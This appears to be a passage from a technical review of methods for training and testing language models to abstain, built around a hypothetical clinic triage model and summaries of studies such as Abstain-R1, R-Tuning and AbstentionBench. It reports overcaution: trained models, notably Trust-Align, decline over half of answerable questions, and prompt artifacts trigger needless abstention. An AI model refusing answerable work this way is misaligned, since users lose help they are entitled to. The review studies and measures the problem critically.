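These rewards make abstaining more attractive when the model can explain what is missing. Let *q* be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, *a* the chance of a correct answer if it is answerable, and *s* the chance of a correct clarification if it isn't. If the format point is the same either way, abstaining has the higher expected reward when

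$$q > \frac{1 + a}{1.3 + 0.7s + a}$$

With *a* at 0.5, a model that can always identify the missing fact should abstain when *q* is above 0.6, while a model that never can should abstain only when *q* is above 0.83. But the rewards don't train a model to admit ignorance. When it knows a problem is answerable, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so it should always guess.

The team tested several versions on about 2,900 questions. The last column gives the share of unanswerable questions on which the model both abstained and gave a correct clarification.

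| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: clarified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
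| Both, without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Both, without the clarification reward | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Both, without the penalty for abstaining on answerable problems | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The model needed supervised targets to learn what to write after "I don't know". With reinforcement learning alone, it abstained on 65.1% of unanswerable questions but rarely identified why they were unanswerable. The clarification reward raised the rate of correct clarifications by only about 5 percentage points.

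The version trained without unanswerable questions closely matches the case where builders keep only valid rows. It almost stopped abstaining, but it answered 67.5% of the answerable questions correctly, about 10 points more than Abstain-R1. Abstain-R1 is more accurate than the original model, as the paper emphasises, but teaching it to abstain still substantially reduced its accuracy compared with training on answerable questions alone.

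Liang and colleagues also describe supervised fine-tuning as stronger than putting examples in the prompt, but their results for this model support that only on answerable questions. On unanswerable questions, putting five examples in the prompt led to more abstentions and more correct clarifications than fine-tuning did.

Abstain-R1 abstained on more unanswerable questions than the far larger DeepSeek-R1, which abstained on 52.2% of them. However, DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 78.6% of the answerable questions and abstained on only 8.5% of them. The clarification scores may also favour Abstain-R1, because the reference clarifications came from the same process as its training targets.

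The improvement was smaller on Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test not used in training. Abstention there rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on unanswerable questions and from 15.3% to 16.8% on answerable ones.

Abstain-R1 uses the same "I don't know" whether several answers are possible or none is. One test question, "Which one can we get from an apple tree? Banana or orange?", has no correct option. Another describes a woman losing her sight but omits the details needed to choose between several diagnoses. The model abstained on both and explained the difference in the text that followed. A patient can read that explanation, but a program that routes messages would need a separate marker for each case.

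## Which rows should carry an abstention target, and how many?

When choosing which rows get an abstention target, a person can usually spot ambiguous or out-of-scope messages by reading them. The developer has to test the clinic's model to find unfamiliar questions, because those depend on what that model has learned.

| Kind of row | Who or what can label it | What makes the label out of date |
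|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Annotators | The model starts to receive more context |
| Out of scope | Annotators | The task or the world changes |
| Unfamiliar | A program that checks the model's own answers | Further training, or a different model |

Labels from people stay correct longer than labels from a model, but they can still become outdated. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) builds a test from the wiki of Minecraft, a video game that keeps gaining new items. Before July 2025, the wiki had no page on copper horse armour, so an annotator would probably have labelled a question about its strength as having a false premise. The correct answer is now 4 armour points.

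The wording of the target affects whether it stays correct as the wiki changes. If a page about an item is added later, "I have no information about that item" is still a reasonable reply from a model that hasn't seen the page, but "That item doesn't exist" is wrong. Without access to the wiki, the models in the test denied that something existed in 32.4% of their replies to unanswerable questions.

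### Finding out what a model knows

R-Tuning, the method by Zhang and colleagues, judges each training question by a single answer from the model, which takes little compute but can mislead. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions much more thoroughly. They asked each question using 10 different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

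| Category | Correct answers from the model | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is correct with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is correct with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some random samples are correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | 36% |

For nearly a quarter of the questions, then, a label based on the single most likely answer would depend on which examples happened to be in the prompt. The "unknown" category was reliable, since the models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly after fine-tuning on different kinds of row. But labelling the whole dataset took more than 15 million answers, which is too many for most developers.

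A developer who lacks the correct answers can use the model's consistency instead. In a variant of R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues sampled 10 answers to each question and calculated their entropy:

$$u = -\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j$$

Here *p* is the share of the 10 answers that match answer *j*. The entropy is 0 for ten identical answers, 0.69 for a five-five split, and 2.30 for ten different answers. The team marked the half of the questions with the highest entropy as "unsure" and the rest as "sure".

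Free text needs an extra step, because "8 am", "8:00" and "eight o'clock" are the same answer in different words. If a model gives them four, three and three times, their entropy is 1.09, even though the answer is the same every time. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning before counting them, which gives 0 in this example. An and Xu grouped answers this way for their reward.

Entropy can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, since ten identical wrong answers also have an entropy of 0. Always marking half the rows "unsure" is another weakness. If a model knows 90% of the training questions, at least 40% of the rows will be marked "unsure" even though the model knows the answer.

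The developer should also run these tests under the conditions the model will work in. If the clinic's model can look up the doctors' timetable, a question about Tuesday's hours is unfamiliar only when the timetable doesn't answer it.

### Where to draw the line

A developer who has several answers per question still has to choose how many must be right for the row to get an ordinary target. A natural threshold is the break-even confidence, which is 80% for the clinic. Kang and colleagues used a threshold of about 50%. Gekhman and colleagues gave abstention targets only to questions that the model never got right, so they also trained it to answer questions that it nearly always got wrong.

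Any threshold gives opposite targets to some very similar rows. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) calls this a static conflict. Suppose the clinic's model guesses that two doctors start at 8:00 and is right about only one. The row it got right then has a time as its target and the other has "I don't know", although the model represents the two questions in almost the same way. By Ren's formula, a training step on either row also changes the model's reply to the other, so the model may start declining the question it could answer.

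The CRaFT paper calls a second problem a dynamic conflict. The developer measures the model's knowledge before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes it. A question that was unfamiliar at the start may become answerable halfway through, while its target is still "I don't know". The CRaFT method considers how certain the model is as well as whether it is right, and uses a short trial run to see how fine-tuning changes the model's knowledge.

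A model can also lose knowledge during fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues trained one model only on unknown facts, with the correct answers as targets. It answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly when they stopped training at the best point on a separate development set, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. By then, labels assigned before training would have poorly described what the model knew.

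One way to reduce static conflicts is to remove the borderline rows. The clinic could sample 10 answers per question, give the row an ordinary target if at least nine are right or an abstention target if at most one is right, and drop all other rows. If the samples are independent, a question that the model gets right half the time has only a 2% chance of being kept.

But this repeats the clinic's unanimity filter, using 10 model answers instead of three annotators. A question that the model gets right 70% of the time passes the filter about 15% of the time, and 99.9% of the questions that pass have an ordinary target. Training therefore teaches the model to answer such questions, even though 70% is below the clinic's 80% threshold.

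Borderline rows can also improve ordinary accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues trained each model on one category of facts, and "maybe known" facts gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for "highly known" ones. Most of the gain was on other "maybe known" questions, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. A mixture of all four categories scored 43.5%, so a developer needs only some borderline rows. Every row had an ordinary answer as its target, so the experiment doesn't show how borderline rows affect abstention.

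### Dropping unfamiliar rows or relabelling them

Gekhman and colleagues tested omission directly. They built datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, trained a model on each, and then trained again with the unknown rows removed.

With training stopped at the best point on the development questions, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, removing those rows made almost no difference. The model learns unknown facts slowly and had fitted few of them by then. After 50 epochs it had fitted them all, and the models that trained on them did worse than the models that didn't, by more when there were more unknown rows. Over all the runs, a straight line described test accuracy well:

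$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of training rows, and the other two are the numbers of known and unknown rows that the model has learned. Learning an unknown row therefore does about as much harm as learning a known row does good. The harm also spreads to unrelated questions. For example, learning where an obscure place is can make the model more likely to answer wrongly about who founded a company.

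Dropping the unknown rows prevents this damage, but the team acknowledges that it also removes rows that could teach the model to express uncertainty. They therefore tried keeping these rows, with "I don't know" as the target, in a dataset where half the facts were unknown. They report accuracy on the questions the model answered. Converting this to shares of all questions makes the downside easier to see.

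| Target on unknown rows | Training stopped | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | At the best point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | After 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | At the best point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | After 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best stopping point, relabelling reduced wrong answers by 34.6 percentage points and right answers by 6.7 points. If a right answer scores +1 and an abstention 0, the relabelled model scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.2.

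Accuracy on answered questions was 61.8% at both stopping points, which the team takes as a sign that relabelling reduces overfitting. That seems right, but longer training still lowered the share of questions the model answered, from 58.7% to 55.6%. The model probably also abstained too often. If the test had the same mix as the dataset, 36% of its questions were unknown to the model, so even at the best stopping point the model declined at least 5% of all questions despite having some knowledge of the answer.

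These results come from one model and short factual questions. They include no comparison of relabelling and dropping at the same level of abstention, which could be made, for example, by adding a confidence threshold to the model trained only on known facts.

### Rewriting replies in chat data

Luo and colleagues found that, in general chat data, rewriting replies as abstentions was far more reliable than deleting rows or doubling their weight. They rewrote 1,600 of 64,000 rows, choosing from 80 general-purpose abstentions. The table gives recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The figures in brackets are precision, the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions.

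| Model | No rows rewritten | Random rows | Rows estimated to encourage abstention | Rows estimated to discourage it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% (66.3%) | 38.5% (66.3%) | 43.0% (63.1%) | 49.0% (61.7%) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% (74.6%) | 47.6% (67.2%) | 56.1% (69.4%) | 63.2% (63.8%) |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% (72.5%) | 47.5% (72.3%) | 62.8% (66.0%) | 49.3% (71.7%) |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% (77.0%) | 50.2% (72.7%) | 59.7% (70.7%) | 63.3% (67.7%) |

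With the better choice of rows, recall rose by 14 to 21 percentage points, a large effect for 2.5% of the data.

In a parallel experiment on refusing dangerous requests, deleting rows had little effect. On one set of harmful prompts, the unmodified model scored 0.792 for refusing, compared with 0.784 after selected rows were deleted and 0.763 after random rows were deleted. Rewriting the selected replies as refusals raised the score to as high as 0.880, and rewriting them as agreement to help lowered it to as low as 0.334.

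This suggests that dropping a few per cent of the rows from a broad chat dataset won't by itself affect a model's abstention much. Keeping those rows but changing their replies could have changed the model's behaviour substantially.

The added abstentions were often wrong, however. Precision fell in every case where the team chose the rows deliberately. Luo and colleagues also report accuracy, which is apparently the share of questions on which the model chose correctly between answering and abstaining. With the best rows, accuracy was 0.1 to 0.6 points lower than before, so the added abstentions must have been wrong about as often as they were right. Luo and colleagues argue that the models didn't simply refuse more often, because F1 improved, but F1 doesn't count answerable questions that the model answered correctly.

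Part of the problem may be that the team replaced each reply without checking whether the original answer was correct. They wanted to measure how much influence the rows had. A developer building a real dataset would read the rows before replacing any replies.

The prompts selected in the experiment tended to resemble unanswerable questions. But abstention targets achieved much less when the team chose the prompts that the model's activations marked most strongly as unanswerable, probably because many of these already had abstaining replies. The best candidates seem to be prompts that call for abstention but have a fluent answer. A developer might find them with a small model, because rows chosen using OLMo2-1B usually also worked much better than random rows for the three other models.

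### How many abstention rows?

The share of abstention rows affects how readily a model abstains. Suppose the clinic adds a "neither" label for out-of-scope messages, which make up a share *b* of its real messages and a share *a* of its training rows. If the messages of each kind are otherwise typical, a well-trained classifier gives "neither" the odds

$$\text{odds in training} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}$$

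In the clinic's sample, *b* is 0.08. If the clinic makes half its training rows out of scope, the model's odds that a message is out of scope will be 11.5 times too high. A message with a 10% chance of being out of scope then gets a probability of 56%, and the model declines it. The clinic can correct this by subtracting 2.44, the natural logarithm of 11.5, from the score of "neither". A language model has no single output to correct, so its developer has to be more careful about the mix of training rows.

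Using the natural share avoids the distortion but may provide too few examples. In Shi, Zhao and Song's maths experiments, 1% was too few, while 50% badly hurt Llama's accuracy on solvable problems. Luo and colleagues rewrote 1.25%, 2.5% and 5% of their rows and found that the effect generally grew as they rewrote more. Their models already declined more than a third of unanswerable questions, so a small share could strengthen existing behaviour, but a model that hardly ever abstains probably needs a larger share.

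The best percentage of abstention rows varies by dataset. A sensible procedure is to train with several percentages and compare how often each resulting model answers when it should abstain and abstains when it should answer, using test messages with the same mix of inputs as real use.

### Over-abstention after training

Thakur and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake in Abstain-R1 and two Trust-Align models, which another team also trained to abstain. Their test has 700 answerable questions and 300 whose answers appeared on the Minecraft wiki only after March 2025. The model gets five passages from that month's version of the wiki and may also use its own knowledge.

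Trust-Align trains a model to answer only from the documents it receives. It uses preference optimisation, which means training on pairs of better and worse replies. In the table, the attempt rates of the first and third models follow from their published accuracy figures.

| Model | Unanswerable: abstained correctly | Answerable: attempted | Answerable: accuracy over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
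| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | Not reported |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |

Trust-Align more than doubled the smaller model's correct abstentions, but the model also declined over half of the questions that had answers. The original model scored 43.2% on the questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, and its overall score implies about 57% on the rest. The trained model therefore declined questions only somewhat harder than the ones it attempted, and the original model could have answered many of them.

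Thakur and colleagues point out that Trust-Align wasn't designed for this setting, because it trains the model to abstain when the documents don't contain the answer, even if the model could answer without them. This can explain only a small part of the result, since for 91% of the answerable questions, the five passages included the one from which the question was written.

Abstain-R1 did better, although most of its apparent improvement came from its prompt. The prompt alone raised the original model's correct abstentions from 35.7% to 75.7% and cut its attempts to 75.9%. Training added 12 percentage points of correct abstentions and lowered attempts by about 3 points. A developer should therefore try the new prompt on the original model before crediting the training data.

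Some models manage both tasks without over-abstaining so much. Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model, abstained correctly on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. However, it is far larger than the three trained models, so its result doesn't show that better training rows would have fixed them.

### Contrast rows

A model can over-abstain because it has learned a superficial cue. If every clinic message that mentions money has an abstention target, the model may decline to answer "I couldn't afford my insulin and now I'm vomiting". The clinic should therefore pair abstention rows with very similar rows that are answerable. Kang and colleagues' control condition showed that putting abstention targets on the wrong rows doesn't teach a model when to abstain.

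Thakur and colleagues' method of writing test questions could also produce such pairs. A language model uses old wiki pages to write a short scenario about a player, then adds a question about a fact from either an old page or a new one. Both kinds of question therefore share the same style and setting. The team rejected questions with revealing words such as "new" or "recently".

They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds using only their words. Its AUROC was 0.57, close to chance, without the names of game items and 0.80 with them. A developer can run the same check on training rows. If a word-counting program can identify which rows have abstention targets, a language model can learn the same shortcut.

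Realistic detail also matters, since correct abstentions rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, averaged over 10 models, when the team removed the scenarios and asked the questions alone. Training rows with only a bare question may therefore be easier than the messages the model will receive. These results come from testing, and none of the experiments here measured how much contrast rows reduce over-abstention.

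### Does abstention carry over to new subjects?

Zhang and colleagues trained on half the subjects in a dataset and tested on the other half. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is high if the right answers rank above the wrong ones. The table shows the results on the new subjects. ParaRel is the set of facts that An and Xu also used, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

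| Model | ParaRel: ordinary fine-tuning | ParaRel: R-Tuning | MMLU: ordinary fine-tuning | MMLU: R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 78.1 | 74.6 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 64.1 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 77.4 |

The largest model gained 10 points or more on both, but two of the four results for the smaller models got worse. The team calls refusal a task-independent "meta-skill", but these results are too mixed to support that claim. They also report that R-Tuning made LLaMA-7B refuse at least 95% of the questions in each of three unanswerable sets, compared with 18% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. Those sets had no answerable questions, so the scores may partly reflect indiscriminate refusal.

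Trust-Align's results on Minecraft show how this can happen. The model still tended to abstain on the new subject, but it was less accurate about when to do so.

Abstention transfers even less reliably between kinds of input. Luo and colleagues selected their rows using questions that nobody can answer and questions with false premises, and recall rose most on those two types. It rose much less on questions that leave out necessary context, where rewriting random rows often worked better. This fits Itai and colleagues' finding that ambiguity and missing knowledge correspond to largely separate directions in a model's activations. The clinic therefore needs separate rows to teach its model to ask a dizzy patient for more details, and shouldn't expect "I don't know" rows about doctors' hours to do so.

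## How should a model trained to abstain be tested?

Developers often filter the test set by the same rule as the training set. If the clinic tests its model only on messages that all three annotators gave the same label, every test message has a correct label, so abstaining can only lower the model's score.

A test of abstention needs to allow four outcomes: the model answers correctly, answers wrongly, abstains when it should, or abstains when it should have answered. The filtered test set has no messages on which the model should abstain, so it can't show whether the model abstains when it should.

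### Two models for the clinic

Suppose the clinic collects 1,000 new messages in the same mix as before: 800 with a unanimous label, 120 on which the annotators disagreed and 80 out of scope. It tries two new models. Model A always answers, and model B can abstain.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous messages: right | 760 | 730 |
| Unanimous messages: wrong | 40 | 30 |
| Unanimous messages: abstained | 0 | 40 |
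| Other messages: answered | 200 | 50 |
| Other messages: abstained | 0 | 150 |

On the 800 unanimous messages, A is right 95.0% of the time and B 91.3%, so a developer who saw only those would choose A. The ranking reverses when all 1,000 messages are scored, with +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and any answer to the other 200 counted as wrong. A then gets 760 − 4 × 240 = −200, and B gets 730 − 4 × 80 = +410. Sending every message to the nurse would score 0, so by this measure the clinic would be better off with no model than with A.

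Adding a penalty to the filtered test isn't enough to reveal this. The table gives the scores for several penalties.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | A, 800 messages | B, 800 messages | A, all 1,000 | B, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 760 | 730 | 760 | 730 |
| 1 | 720 | 700 | 520 | 650 |
| 4 | 600 | 610 | −200 | 410 |
| 9 | 400 | 460 | −1,400 | 10 |

On the filtered messages, B scores higher than A only when the penalty is above 3, and at 4 it leads by just 10 points. On all 1,000 messages, B leads at any penalty above 0.19.

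Counting every answer to the other 200 messages as wrong is harsh, though. When three annotators split, at least one agrees with whichever label the model gives. The clinic could instead score the answer against each vote and average the results, so a majority label would earn ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 4, or −0.67. An answer to an out-of-scope message may also do little harm. If the model files a question about a bill as "routine", whoever opens the routine messages can forward it.

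The next table uses more lenient assumptions: 30 of B's 50 answers were to split messages, 20 were to out-of-scope ones, and both models give the majority label on split messages.

| Split messages | Out-of-scope messages | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer is wrong | Any answer is wrong | −200 | 410 |
| Scored against each vote | Any answer is wrong | 200 | 510 |
| Any answer is right | Any answer is wrong | 400 | 560 |
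| Any answer is right | Answers score 0 | 720 | 640 |

A does better than B only in the bottom row. If either label is acceptable on a split message, the two models tie when the penalty for answering an out-of-scope message is about 1.3 points. The clinic therefore has to find out how much harm a misfiled bill does before it can be sure that B is better.

### Measuring abstention

The next table compares the two models under the strict scoring, in which the 200 split and out-of-scope messages all call for abstention.

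| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (share of messages answered) | 100% | 81.0% |
| Selective risk (errors among those answers) | 24.0% | 9.9% |
| Abstention recall (share of the 200 on which the model abstained) | 0% | 75.0% |
| Abstention precision (share of abstentions that were on the 200) | Undefined | 78.9% |

On the 800 unanimous messages alone, recall would be undefined for both models and B's precision would be 0%.

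None of these numbers is enough alone. A model can reach 100% recall by abstaining on everything, or a very low selective risk by answering only one easy question. A risk–coverage curve shows the trade-off. The developer ranks the test inputs by the model's confidence, then plots selective risk as the model answers a growing share of them, starting with those it is most confident about. Geifman and El-Yaniv's results at four levels of coverage are points on such curves.

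The curve also allows a fairer comparison of A and B. The clinic could apply a confidence threshold to A so that it also answers 810 messages, then compare the errors. If A makes about 80 errors, B's training offers no improvement over a threshold.

Precision and recall count all 40 of B's abstentions on unanimous messages as mistakes. But B might have answered some of them wrong, and abstaining on those isn't over-abstention. The clinic can check by making B guess on all 40. If B gets 24 right and 16 wrong, answering them would have scored −40 with a penalty of 4 per wrong answer, so leaving them to the nurse was better.

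Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, use forced guesses in this way on factual questions that all have answers. After each abstention, they ask the model for its best guess. They then calculate the share of wrong answers that the model withheld, the share of right answers that it kept, and

$$J = \text{errors withheld} + \text{right answers kept} - 1$$

*J* is 0 for a model that abstains at random or on everything, and 1 for a perfect model. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

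| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors withheld | Right answers kept | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about abstaining | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% | 0.044 |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.345 |
| Threshold on the model's stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% | 0.482 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.444 |

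The "I don't know" instruction gave the lowest selective risk, but the model withheld more than half of its right answers. On Llama 3 8B, the same instruction cut coverage to 0.2%. I-CALM is a longer prompt that asks the model for its confidence, states payoffs and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. It did slightly worse than a plain threshold here, but Zong and colleagues report that its *J* was 28.7% higher, on average across three models, than that of the best alternative at the same coverage.

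A forced guess isn't always the answer the model would have given without the option to abstain. The clinic should therefore treat *J* as an estimate, especially if small changes to the prompt change the model's answers.

### Why most benchmarks reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard tests are one reason language models state plausible falsehoods instead of admitting uncertainty. Most benchmarks use binary grading, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

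Their proof assumes that every question has an answer that would score 1 and that abstaining always scores 0. A filtered test set meets both conditions. If the clinic adds "Why did you bill me twice?" to the test and makes abstaining the correct response, even binary grading rewards abstaining on that message. Unfamiliar questions do have correct answers, so the developer has to change the scoring for those.

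Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025, and nine used binary grading with no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

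One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error, but this doesn't measure abstention either. A model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated, even though it gave the user wrong answers instead of abstaining.

Instead of adding more specialised tests of hallucination, Kalai and colleagues propose changing the mainstream ones. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This makes *t* the break-even confidence. (For a *t* of 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

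Stating the threshold matters because, when the prompt doesn't give the penalty for a wrong answer, how often a model should abstain to score best depends on a value it can't see. If the prompt gives the penalty, a single model can adapt and do best at every value. The paper calls this behavioural calibration, and a developer can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds.

The proposal doesn't solve the problem of ambiguous inputs. In the paper's example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model replies about mobiles. The paper defines an error using only the prompt and the reply, so this reply can't count as one. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" leave out other useful replies, such as asking the user a question.

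### Do models follow a stated threshold?

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, tested four frontier models. According to Moon's summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored lower than a model that always abstains.

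Moon then tried the idea on much smaller open models. The main experiment used 500 short factual questions and 12 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three training stages of four model families. The prompt stated the threshold and the score for abstaining. In some runs it also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the share of questions on which the models abstained.

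| Model | No extra line: *t* = 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 | With the extra line: *t* = 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80%, 70%, 68% | 97%, 97%, 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8%, 4%, 3% | 82%, 76%, 78% |
| Mean of the 12 models | 24%, 20%, 19% | 93%, 91%, 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19%, 17%, 19% | 63%, 66%, 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17%, 16%, 14% | 38%, 40%, 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference to abstention when the prompt included that line, and slightly reduced it when the prompt did not. A developer who tested only the prompt with the extra line, at one threshold, might conclude that these models were following the scoring rule.

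Checking individual questions was a stricter test. A model that follows the rule, and whose confidence doesn't depend on the threshold, should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the 12 models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did it on 40%.

Abstaining on over 90% of the questions can be rational if a model estimates that it has less than a 50% chance of being right on almost all of them. But here the models' judgements of their own answers supported answering many more. Moon had each model judge whether its answer was correct, converted these judgements into calibrated probabilities, and used a separate program to apply the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right.

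When Moon calibrated the external threshold on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA's more obscure questions, it did worse at 0.75 than abstaining on everything. The clinic should therefore calibrate any threshold on its own patients' messages.

Researchers disagree about whether training can fix this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that it can, and attributes earlier failures to rewards with an unstable scale and to losing the signal from the stated target. Moon had less success with supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3, trained on prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should answer more questions at a lower threshold. Training at four thresholds corrected this, so that the answer rate fell as the threshold rose.

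That improvement was fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer about 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from very few. These results come from small models and one style of question, but they show that testing with a single prompt can easily mislead.

### Abstaining because the prompt offers it

Offering "Unknown" as an answer can also trigger abstention. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three language models 1,000 logic problems. The models had to judge whether a conclusion was true or false given some statements, and every problem had a definite answer. With "Unknown" added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option exam questions had little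 effect.

The team then replaced "Unknown" with random words such as "Cerulean". The models chose these almost as often as "Unknown", and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When the researchers removed the third option, accuracy on the previously declined problems was about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet when the models were asked why they had abstained, they gave the problem being unanswerable as the reason in at least 94.6% of cases.

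Ling and colleagues conclude that this abstention reflects a bias rather than an inability to answer. The random-word results are good evidence that offering a third option matters more than its name. The 66% figure is weaker evidence, because a model with that accuracy still gets about a third of the problems wrong. With a penalty of 4 per wrong answer, answering those problems would score −0.70 on average, so abstaining would be better. The prompts stated no penalty, so they gave the models no threshold for how confident to be before answering.

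So adding "unclear" to the list of options can change the result even if the model's knowledge doesn't change. The clinic should test the model with exactly the options it will have in use.

### Benchmarks with unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* tests models on the kinds of input missing from the fine-tuning data. It has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, covering subjects including medicine, maths, moral dilemmas and web searches. For three maths and science datasets, it pairs each original question with an unanswerable copy, made by deleting everything before the final sentence. A word problem might be reduced to "How many apples are left?", with no mention of how many there were at the start.

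The 20 models tested, including GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best current systems would do. Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on a small set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. Size hardly mattered, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average score.

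Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did worse. On the benchmark, two of them had recall 24% lower on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Allowing one of them more working improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The working often included doubts about the question that the final answer did not reflect. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models did not abstain even when their internal states indicated that a problem had no solution.

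The benchmark's researchers tested a Llama 3.1 model across its training stages and found that it generally got better at abstaining. During supervised fine-tuning, however, its recall fell sharply on questions that lack necessary context. The researchers suggest this happened because the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. We would expect the same effect from the gradient argument, but the researchers didn't test their explanation by adding more of these questions to the data.

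The benchmark's main weakness is its grader, Llama 3.1 8B, which decides whether each reply is an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it makes mistakes equally often in both directions, measured differences in recall between models shrink by about a quarter. For example, true recalls of 40% and 80% would appear as 42% and 73%. The grader's prompt also includes the expected label, with a warning that it may be wrong, which may sometimes bias the grader towards the expected behaviour.

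Jung and Gonen (2026) simplified grading in *PHANTOMBENCH* by asking only about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names into 62,411 new ones, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike", and kept only those that never appear in a collection of over 2 trillion tokens of text. If a model doesn't abstain, its reply counts as a hallucination.

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated in 33.4% of replies when asked what an invented thing meant, and in 16.2% when asked whether it existed. Questions that presuppose the thing exists therefore seem harder to decline. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

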